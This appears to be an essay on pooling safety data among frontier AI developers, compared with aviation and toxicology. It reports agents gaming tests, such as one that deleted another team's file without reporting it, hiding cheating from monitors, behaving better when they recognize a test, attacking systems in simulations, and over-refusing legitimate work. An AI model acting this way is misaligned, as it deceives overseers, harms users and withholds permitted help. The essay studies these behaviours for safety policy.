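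The security centers have more trouble getting members to contribute. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn used an economic model in 2003 to show that sharing could give firms the same security at lower cost, but that without incentives each firm would try to benefit from the others' spending while withholding its own information. Contributions can also depend heavily on a few sources. The US government runs an automated exchange of threat data under a 2015 cybersecurity sharing law. The volume of data shared through it fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, and the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general attributed much of the fall to one federal agency that had stopped contributing.

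Safety data about AI goes out of date quickly, so even a short delay makes it much less useful. This gives a data-sharing pool some leverage over members that take data without contributing any. The pool could send new records to contributors first and to everyone else a few weeks later. This might work well for ordinary findings, but delaying a warning about a serious vulnerability would leave non-contributors' users exposed for those weeks. The pool would therefore need to send urgent warnings to everyone immediately, and these are also the records that free riders most want.

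## Can AI developers agree on how to measure safety?

AI developers have no agreed measure of how safe a model is, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly disagreeing about how to measure even a model's capabilities. Airlines and drug companies have agreed measures of safety, but these are cruder than outsiders might expect, and experts still argue over them. AI developers could probably agree on how to record some events, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission, but they are much further from agreeing on how much danger those events represent.

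### What a settled metric looks like

Aviation's crudest safety metric is the number of fatal accidents per million flights. An airline with two fatal accidents in 8 million flights has a rate of 0.25. Under international rules, an accident must happen between when someone boards the aircraft to fly and when everyone has left it, and a death counts if it follows within 30 days. Airlines can compare their rates because deaths and flights are hard to hide.

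Analysts still disagree about which crashes to count. In 2015, a Germanwings pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountainside, and a suspected bomb brought down a Russian airliner over Egypt. IATA treated both as deliberate acts and left their 374 deaths out of its accident total for the year, which was 136 deaths. Accident rates also depend on whether analysts divide by flights or by hours flown. Most accidents happen near takeoff or landing, so dividing by hours makes airlines with long routes look safer.

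Unstable approaches provide more information about everyday flying. Under the Flight Safety Foundation's widely used criteria, an aircraft should be on the correct path, with its flaps and landing gear set, by 1,000 feet above the airport in instrument conditions or 500 feet in visual conditions. From that height, it should descend at no more than 1,000 feet per minute and fly between its reference landing speed and 20 knots above it. Recorders on different aircraft measure speed and descent in the same units, so software can apply these limits to any airline's flights.

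Airlines can choose different limits to define an unstable approach, or count a breach only if it lasts several seconds. Crews land from about 97% of unstable approaches instead of breaking off to try again, and nearly all of those landings end safely. Some safety experts blame poor discipline, while others suspect that the limits are too strict.

Toxicologists use the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, which is the highest tested dose that caused no detectable harm compared with untreated animals. Suppose they give groups of rats 0, 10, 50 or 250 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight each day. If only the 250-milligram group develops liver damage, the NOAEL is 50. Under FDA guidance for first trials in healthy volunteers, a company would divide this by 6.2 to convert the rat dose to a human one, then usually by a safety factor of 10. That gives a maximum starting dose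 of 0.8 milligrams per kilogram. Companies can compare NOAELs because the studies use the same units and similar designs, and each has its own control group.

A well-known flaw of the NOAEL is that a weaker study can make a drug look safer. If a dose damages the livers of 10% of rats, the chance that none of ten rats shows the damage is 35% (0.9¹⁰). With 50 rats, it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). Test guidelines therefore set minimum group sizes, and some toxicologists prefer to fit a curve to the results from all the doses. Toxicologists also disagree about what counts as harm, since an enlarged liver may be a harmless adaptation to a drug.

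None of these metrics is beyond dispute, but each comes with a procedure that a stranger can repeat and get nearly the same number.

### Counting how often agents cheat

The closest AI equivalent may be the rate at which agents cheat on tasks. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system instead of doing the job properly. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

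The score in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. Because one outside tester ran every model through the same scenarios, these rates are easier to compare than developers' own figures. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, notes that the confidence intervals are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test can distinguish a model that cheats half the time from one that seldom cheats, but it may not reliably rank the models that cheat least.

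Other tests give different rankings. Claude Fable 5.2 tied with Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. AISI counted cheating attempts in its hacking tests, with 475 runs per model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (The Next Web) lists AISI's rates for several models, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

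A single set of runs can produce several cheating rates, depending on which runs are counted. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, they passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all runs, or 37.1% of passes. The paper compares the 37.1% with two earlier audits, one by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. NIST cautions that its cheating figures show what its current tool detected, not how any model behaves in absolute terms.

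The test setting can affect a safety measurement more than the model does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A company that tests its agents one at a time could report a low cheating rate and then deploy them in teams where cheating is common.

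### Does low-stakes cheating predict serious harm?

The main argument for taking these rates seriously, reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), is that small cheats are a warning sign of worse behavior when more is at stake. Some evidence supports this. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

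A cheating rate doesn't measure how much damage a model could do. GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's test, was also one of two models to solve AISI's hardest hacking exercise, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI ran the exercise, described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), with the models' hacking safeguards off. A model that rarely misbehaves but can break into a well-defended network may be more dangerous than a weak model that cheats constantly.

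Good behavior on ordinary tasks also doesn't guarantee good behavior on hacking tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier release in the same series, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than two older OpenAI models. Gray Swan's results also vary by hazard. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models but were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

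### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rivals can also run their own tests on each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 and published their findings that August. They tested publicly available models with some external safeguards relaxed.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation and attempts to undermine oversight. It judged the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to be about as well aligned as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse.

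OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they did well at following higher-priority instructions when instructions conflicted, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

Which behavior is safer depends on how the tester scores a refusal. Suppose two hypothetical models are each asked 100 questions. The first refuses 70, gets 20 right and gets 10 wrong. The second refuses 10, gets 50 right and gets 40 wrong. The first model makes a quarter as many errors per question, but the gap is smaller per answer given (33% wrong against 44%), and it gives 30 fewer correct answers. Members of a data pool could not tell these cases apart if each company shared only a single "hallucination score". If companies shared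 their counts of refusals, right answers and wrong answers, each member could calculate the rate it cared about.

The two companies did not claim their comparison was exact, and each knew its own models better than its rival's. But they did not have to agree on a metric before starting.

### Agreeing on the conclusion but not the evidence

In other dangerous industries, a regulator usually decides how much risk is acceptable. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found this to be common practice in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Some of these official standards are numerical. AI companies, however, mostly govern themselves, using loosely defined thresholds.

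| Industry | Standard | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner design | A failure that would cause a crash should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours | FAA, EASA |
| US nuclear power | Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation | NRC |
| Residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in US food | No more than about one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime | FDA |
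| New medicines in the United States | No single number; the benefits have to outweigh the risks | FDA |

An industry can manage without a single measure of safety if someone has the authority to judge the evidence, as in medicine. AI companies usually judge their own evidence, and outside reviewers can disagree about whether it is good enough.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covering models up to mid-July, rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment as low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic supported the rating with eight claims, most of them judgments of likelihood, for example that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

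METR's best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

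METR's reviews of another risk, that AI could automate research, follow a similar pattern. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

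A toxicologist might agree that a drug is probably safe but still object that the company tested it on too few rats. The toxicologist can calculate how likely a study of ten rats was to miss harm from the drug. Nobody can yet do the same for an alignment test, because nobody knows how often such tests fail to detect a misaligned model.

### The dispute over perplexity

The companies do not agree on how to measure capability either, though it should be easier to measure than safety. Language models learn to predict text one token, or word fragment, at a time. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The model's loss on a text is the average over all its tokens, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

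In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers use this metric to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested using Pachocki's metric to measure this. To pass a limit, a lab would have to show adequate safeguards. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.

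The loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began solving open mathematical problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

A limit in that range could soon matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

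Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), calling loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, before the developer uses reinforcement learning to reward it for doing tasks well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal index of capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the results.

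| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but was less capable than o1 and o3, which were trained with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warned that developers could change their loss by adjusting how they train or test a model. A limit on loss would push them toward reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Kaplan prefers several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

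The companies' figures are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026) adds in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.72. The second model would look much closer to a limit, even though it predicts the text no better.

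Both problems have fairly simple fixes. Developers could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and a trusted third party could hold a secret text for testing everyone's models. Neither fix would remove the differences in reinforcement learning.

### Why a good score can mislead

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls this work tentative, and it covers a single task. If the effect is common, two companies could report rates that differ nearly fivefold because of one sentence in their prompts. A shared data pool would need to record the exact prompt with each result.

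Scores also become less informative once developers aim for them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on safety benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. Toxicologists have the same problem with small studies, and minimum group sizes partly solve it. Data pools have some protection against gaming, because ASIAS members can't advertise their results. A company gains less from gaming a number that customers never see, though it might still want to impress a regulator.

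People also disagree about which harms to measure. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August report covers three catastrophic risks: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has five categories, including persuasion and self-replication. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to consider addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. The choice is simpler for airlines because everyone wants to avoid crashes.

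### Could a pool record events without agreeing on risk?

Supporters of pooling can reply that members need to agree only on which events to record, not on an overall measure of risk. The older pools support this. Airlines contributed recordings without a common safety score, and eTOX copied companies' own terms before anyone translated them.

METR has already recorded AI incidents from four rival companies in a common format. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user wanted and how deceptive it was. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 incidents involve some of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR left out some cheating attempts it found in its own tests, so nobody can use the list to calculate rates.

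This approach works best for events that leave a trace. If an agent connects to a server outside its permitted area, the network log will show the connection whatever the company thinks about long-term risk. Deception is harder to record because someone has to judge what the model was doing. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models often left their cheating out of their written reasoning and, when asked about it, described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI used another AI model to find the cheating, and such monitors make mistakes.

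Suppose that an agent cheats in a share p of runs, and that a company's monitor misses a share m of those runs and wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones. The company will report a rate of

r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If m is 30% and f is 5%, a model that cheats in 10% of runs will appear to cheat in 11.5%, and one that cheats in 1% will appear to cheat in 5.7%. The monitor's errors have turned a tenfold difference into a twofold one. But if the pool knows m and f, it can work backwards:

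p = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

The pool could estimate both error rates by running every member's monitor on the same hand-checked transcripts. AISI did something similar with its own monitor, and still treats its results as lower bounds. The correction is less reliable for very rare events, because a small error in f can exceed the true rate.

Agreement on events would therefore solve much of the problem with the second step of pooling, recording events comparably. Members would still need a way to judge which events matter most. A few events can account for most of the risk, as they did among the nuclear precursors, and the NRC could identify those only because it had a model of how reactors fail. AI developers would have to rely more on expert judgment, as the FDA does with medicines and as CAST did when it scored possible fixes.

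Cotra suggests publishing much more of the underlying evidence, so that companies can try one another's methods and outside scientists can judge the danger for themselves without having to accept anyone's overall score. Even METR, which published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation, did not publish its prompts or code.

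## What changes when the members are a few firms in a race?

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, while ASIAS includes 45 commercial air carriers. Six rivals can agree to share safety data more easily than dozens can, but each finds it harder to stay anonymous and has more to lose by contributing. This difference mostly affects the third step of pooling, handing records over safely. How much it matters depends on what the records contain and on whether a company gains or loses when a rival has an accident.

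### Five suspects

Suppose the pool tells its members that an unnamed company's agent escaped from a test environment. A reader at one of the other companies would have five suspects, whereas a reader at an airline in ASIAS would have 44. If each further detail rules out half of the remaining companies, it takes two details to narrow five suspects to about one, and five details to do the same for 44.

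Some details narrow the list of possible developers faster. At least three Forum members used the same supplier, Irregular, for the hacking tests that went wrong in 2026. If a pool had reported a problem in one of Irregular's tests without naming the developer, a reader at Meta would have immediately thought of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Removing names from a transcript may do little to hide which model wrote it, because models have recognizable styles. In 2025, Sun and colleagues trained software to tell which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97% of the time. It could still detect the differences after another model had rewritten, translated or summarized the text.

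Totals can also reveal what individual companies reported. If two companies report a total of 30 incidents and one reported 12, it knows the other reported 18. With six contributors, each learns only the sum of the other five, but any five that shared their figures could work out the sixth's. A change in membership can also reveal a company's figure. If the total rises from 40 to 52 in the month a seventh company joins, and the others' figures are steady, the newcomer reported 12.

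Statisticians often hide individual figures by adding a random error to the total. The error has to be about as large as one member's contribution, so it distorts the total more when there are few members. If each member reports about 10 incidents, an error of 10 is 17% of the total for six companies but only 2% of the total for 45 airlines.

The best reply is that members may not need to be anonymous to one another. Many lessons, such as a warning to check a test supplier's internet settings, are useful without their source. A trusted third party could know which company filed a report and pass on only the lesson. METR has already handled non-public information from four rival companies, and several companies named themselves when they disclosed their incidents that summer.

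A company that guesses who submitted a safety report can use that in a sales pitch or in lobbying. The Forum's agreement forbids such uses, but it would be hard to prove that a salesperson's hint came from a safety report. De-identification protects airlines much better than it would protect AI developers, who would have to rely on contracts and on the discretion of whoever holds the data.

### What a safety record gives away

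Airlines compete on fares, routes, schedules and comfort, and a record of how a crew landed a 737 reveals little about any of these. Safety information about AI varies more, from details that are harmless to share to those that would be highly valuable to a competitor. The table lists it in rough order, starting with the least revealing.

| Safety information | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|
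| A fault in a supplier's test environment | Almost nothing about the developer's models |
| A jailbreak | A weakness in the model, but little about how the developer built it |
| Counts of incidents and test runs | How much the developer tests, and how often its agents misbehave |
| Dangerous-capability results for an unreleased model | What the next product can do, and perhaps when it will arrive |
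| Full transcripts of agents at work | How the model solves problems, and material for training a competitor |
| A training method that makes models safer | Part of how the developer trains its models |

Transcripts rank high because they can be used for distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Forum's executive director told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) that distillation transfers the teacher's capabilities but not its safeguards. The testimony was about foreign rivals who copy models on an industrial scale, but a pool that gave its members millions of one another's transcripts would supply the same kind of training data. The holder of the transcripts could avoid this by letting analysts search them on its own machines and releasing only the findings. METR's investigators worked in a similar way, on OpenAI's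 premises, when they studied the Hugging Face intrusion.

Safety methods are harder to separate from what companies sell. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a model on people's judgments of its behavior, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also used the approach to train ChatGPT. The researchers had published the method, so companies sometimes share valuable safety work, but much less money depended on it in 2017.

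A developer could share the results of its capability tests on the day it releases a model and lose little, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale and developers advertise what their models can do. Sharing at release wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally, and it would come too late to warn a rival that is about to test a similar model.

The Frontier Model Forum has so far concentrated on less revealing kinds of information, such as jailbreaks, and says its channel also protects members' intellectual property. Meserole recommends that channels for frontier AI risks focus on "signal rather than volume", so that important warnings don't get lost. A few selected warnings reveal less than bulk records would, but analysts can't calculate a failure rate from them, and a single striking warning is easier to trace to its source than one entry among thousands.

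### When does sharing pay?

Even if a company could share a fix without revealing anything else, it might prefer to keep it. Suppose that sharing the fix would cut a rival's yearly accident risk by d. If an accident at the rival would cost the sharer L, the yearly benefit to the sharer is d × L. Sharing pays if this is more than C, the value of the lead it gives up:

d × L > C.

In a hypothetical case, the fix cuts the rival's risk by 2 percentage points, and the firm that shares it gives up $300 million worth of its lead.

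| Cost to the sharer of a rival's accident | Benefit of sharing | Benefit minus lost lead |
|---|---|---|
| −$2 billion (it wins the rival's customers) | −$40 million | −$340 million |
| $5 billion | $100 million | −$200 million |
| $15 billion | $300 million | 0 |
| $20 billion | $400 million | $100 million |

The company keeps the fix to itself at $5 billion and shares it at $20 billion. If it can give the fix to all five rivals without losing any more of its lead, the benefit is five times as large and the break-even point falls from $15 billion to $3 billion. In a close race, though, the company would probably lose more of its lead by helping five rivals than by helping one.

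Trading fixes can be profitable even when giving one away is not. Suppose that the rival offers an equally good fix in return, and that an accident of its own would cost each company $30 billion. The rival's fix is then worth $600 million a year to the first company in reduced risk. The effects on their leads cancel out, because each gives up $300 million and gains $300 million. With L at $5 billion, each company's net gain is $700 million. But a company that took the rival's fix and gave nothing would gain $900 million, so the pool has to restrict access to companies that contribute.

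Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing suggests that both C and L could be large. The company told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence, and that its models' capabilities may therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The filing also warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

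But L is only the part of the damage that falls on the sharer. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on its victims, and a company can't lose more than it is worth. Companies acting in their own interest will therefore share less than would be best for everyone, even if they estimate the risks correctly.

Knowing more about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled teams racing to build a powerful AI first, which can speed up by skimping on safety. They found that the risk of disaster could rise as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities. For example, a team that knows it is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety might win the race. The model assumes that the winner takes everything and does not include teams that share fixes, but its result is still a reason for a pool to exchange fixes and warnings more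 freely than capability results.

### Do airlines gain or lose when a rival crashes?

The sign of L is an empirical question, and economists have studied it for airlines using share prices. They predict how a company's shares would have moved with the market, then attribute the difference between the actual and predicted movements, called the abnormal return, to the crash. A rival's shares may fall because passengers become afraid of flying (contagion) or rise because passengers change airlines (switching).

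An airline's crash can both help and hurt its rivals. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) measured how much each airline's markets overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed. It found evidence that closer competitors gained from passengers switching, alongside a general loss from contagion. The balance seems to depend on how bad the accident is. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' share prices fell after large disasters but rose after accidents with few deaths.

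Studies disagree about whether a crash affects companies other than the airline involved. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, in *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, cite a 1987 study that found an effect only on the airline that crashed. Their own analysis of 610 incidents from 1995 to 2019 found contagion to the wider aviation sector, though less after 2010. They also mention research in which the stock market as a whole lost an average of over $60 billion after an aviation disaster, although the actual loss was no more than $1 billion, and began to recover within two days. A fall in a rival's shares therefore does not always last.

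Aircraft manufacturers are a closer match for AI developers in that there are few of them. In *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) looked at eight events in the first half of 2024: seven incidents without deaths and one critical report by accident investigators. The table shows average abnormal returns over the three trading days around each event.

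| Companies | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.69% |
| Airbus | +2.11% |
| Embraer | +2.50% |
| 55 airlines | −0.48% (not statistically significant) |
| Airlines with more Boeings in their fleets than the median | −1.47% |
| The other airlines | +1.15% |

Boeing's rivals gained from its troubles. The evidence covers eight events, but it is weakened because three of them fell on consecutive trading days in March and share some of the same price movements. Beyer's *The “Blowout Effect”* examined only the first event, the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, and found an industry-wide loss of nearly 5% using a sample of 19 aviation companies. For the same event, Cró and colleagues found no significant loss among airlines and a 4.35% gain for Airbus. The two studies used different sets of companies, which may explain part of the difference.

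If AI developers are in a similar position, a rival's catastrophe would hurt them, but its minor failures might help them. They would then have the strongest reason to share fixes for the worst accidents and little selfish reason to share fixes for minor failures. That is a problem because a pool depends on a steady supply of reports about minor events.

### Signs of spillover after July 2026

Economists could not have done the same kind of study on OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of July 2026, because neither company was publicly traded. Other companies' actions that summer suggest that they expected to share the cost.

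Within a day of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, reported renewed calls for regulation and for other ways of testing frontier models. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that on July 24 many companies with no part in the incident signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were among the signers, and OpenAI and Google joined later. On July 27, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open-source cyberdefense tools. Perrigo interprets these moves as an effort to prevent a crackdown.

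Although the incident was a threat to the makers of open models, the same companies also used it to promote those models. Hugging Face said it had been able to detect the intrusion only with a Chinese open-weights model, after a closed model refused to help. Nvidia cited this as a reason for defenders to have models they can run themselves.

Government action against one developer can affect others. In June, after the US government intervened against Anthropic's models, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that this style of regulation had a "chilling effect" on research. The public may not distinguish much between developers. Another Fortune (2026) article cites a poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. The article argues that by promoting itself as the safe company, Anthropic implies that the whole industry is unsafe.

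There are also signs of competition over safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI warned in September that its new model's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. Anthropic was meanwhile promoting updated models with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. A developer with stricter safeguards therefore risks losing business, which adds to the cost of adopting a shared fix before rivals do, though this evidence doesn't show that customers left OpenAI because of the July incident.

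The evidence favors a positive L for an incident as large as July's, mainly through regulation, but nobody has estimated whether L is closer to $5 billion or $20 billion. L is higher for some Forum members than for others. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a serious accident at either company would directly cost its investors money.

### Small groups organize more easily

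The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups are better than large ones at providing things that benefit all their members. Suppose a safety study would cost $50 million and be worth $600 million to an industry. If six companies share the benefit equally, each gets $100 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole study. If 45 companies share it, each gets about $13 million, and none would pay alone. Members of a small group can also see more easily who is not contributing. Six companies form only 15 pairs, so each can know what every other one has shared, while 45 companies form 990 pairs.

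The Forum's record gives Olson's argument some support. All six members joined its sharing agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without a larger body organizing it. But in May 2026 the Forum was still asking for clearer frameworks and protections to "enable and incentivize" sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), which suggests that having a small number of members has not been enough.

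Olson also noted that companies in the same market differ from other groups because each would like to have fewer competitors. If a company loses its lead by sharing a study it paid for, the six members do not benefit equally. A small group also depends more on everyone joining. SpaceX's AI division, which makes the Grok models, is not one of the Forum's six members, and its absence leaves a larger gap than one missing airline would leave in ASIAS.

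### Are developers more like airlines or aircraft makers?

Aviation's main data pool consists mostly of companies that fly aircraft, not the few that design them. When two airlines compare landings in a 737, they are comparing how they use a product neither of them made. Frontier AI developers design their own products, so Boeing and Airbus may be a better comparison. Those two have not pooled their design data the way airlines pool their flight recordings.

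The airlines have even discouraged the manufacturers from competing on safety. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes an Airbus advertisement that implied its aircraft were safer than Boeing's. Many airlines objected strongly, and Airbus withdrew the advertisement. They had good reason to object, since many fly both makes and they lose passengers when people lose confidence in flying.

In AI, companies that use models in their own work, such as banks, hospitals and software firms, are the counterparts of airlines. There are thousands of them, so de-identification could work. Many use the same models, and their records reveal little about how a developer trained one. They also have a stake in their supplier's safety, as airlines do. Airlines that relied heavily on Boeing lost value in 2024. *The effects of negative reputational contagion on international airlines* found that the two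 737 MAX crashes affected the share prices of airlines with major orders for the aircraft, especially low-cost carriers. A pool of deployers could compare how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use, then press developers to fix the problem, as airlines do with manufacturers.

Such a pool would miss a great deal. Deployers don't see models before release, and the incidents in Irregular's tests involved no customer, so no deployer had a record of them. Deployers can restrict an agent's permissions or require a person to approve its actions, but they generally can't retrain the model, so fixing it is up to the developer. Deployers could therefore supply much of the routine data, but developers would still need their own channel for reporting what happens inside their companies.

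Drug companies have shown that firms designing competing products can run a channel for sharing safety data, at least for records as harmless to share as those of control animals. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent may be reports of faults in test environments.

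## Does antitrust law allow AI developers to cooperate as airlines do?

US antitrust law probably allows AI developers to pool most kinds of safety records, but it may forbid them to agree to delay a dangerous model, which is an important safety fix. Airlines rarely have this problem because few of their safety fixes reduce the number of seats they can sell. Fear of lawsuits has also prevented some conversations between AI developers that might well have been legal, but it only partly explains why they share so little.

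### What the law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, which means the companies can't defend them by showing that they meant well or that the agreement did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", asking whether they harm competition more than they help it. They would normally judge a safety data pool this way.

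Companies can break antitrust law by exchanging information, even if they don't agree on how to use it. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that supplied about 90% of the market in the southeastern United States. They had told one another, on request, the latest prices they were charging particular customers. In 1978 the Court said that such exchanges are not automatically illegal and can make a market work better. Whether an exchange is legal depends on the structure of the industry and the kind of information shared.

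Exchanges among a few firms draw the most suspicion because they make collusion easier to sustain. A company that has secretly agreed to keep its prices high needs to know that its partners are doing the same, and it could check this with current figures from four or five rivals. AI developers could misuse some safety data in a similar way. If they exchanged dangerous-capability results for unreleased models, each could see how close the others were to a release, and all of them could slow down without fear of being overtaken. But a rival could also learn from the same results about a hazard it is about to face.

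In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines over a shared database of fares, alleging that they used it to negotiate price increases. It has brought no such case over ASIAS, the aviation safety data-sharing program, whose members agree not to use the pooled data commercially.

### The safe zone and its withdrawal

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, used to tell companies which information exchanges they would normally not challenge. They published the best-known conditions in 1996, for hospitals and other health care providers that wanted to compare prices and costs. Lawyers in other industries adopted the same conditions as a rule of thumb.

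| Condition | Would a pool of the Frontier Model Forum's six members meet it? |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the exchange | Yes, if an organization such as METR held the data |
| The data are more than three months old | Only if the pool held back recent records |
| At least five firms contribute to each statistic | Yes, as long as no more than one member stays out |
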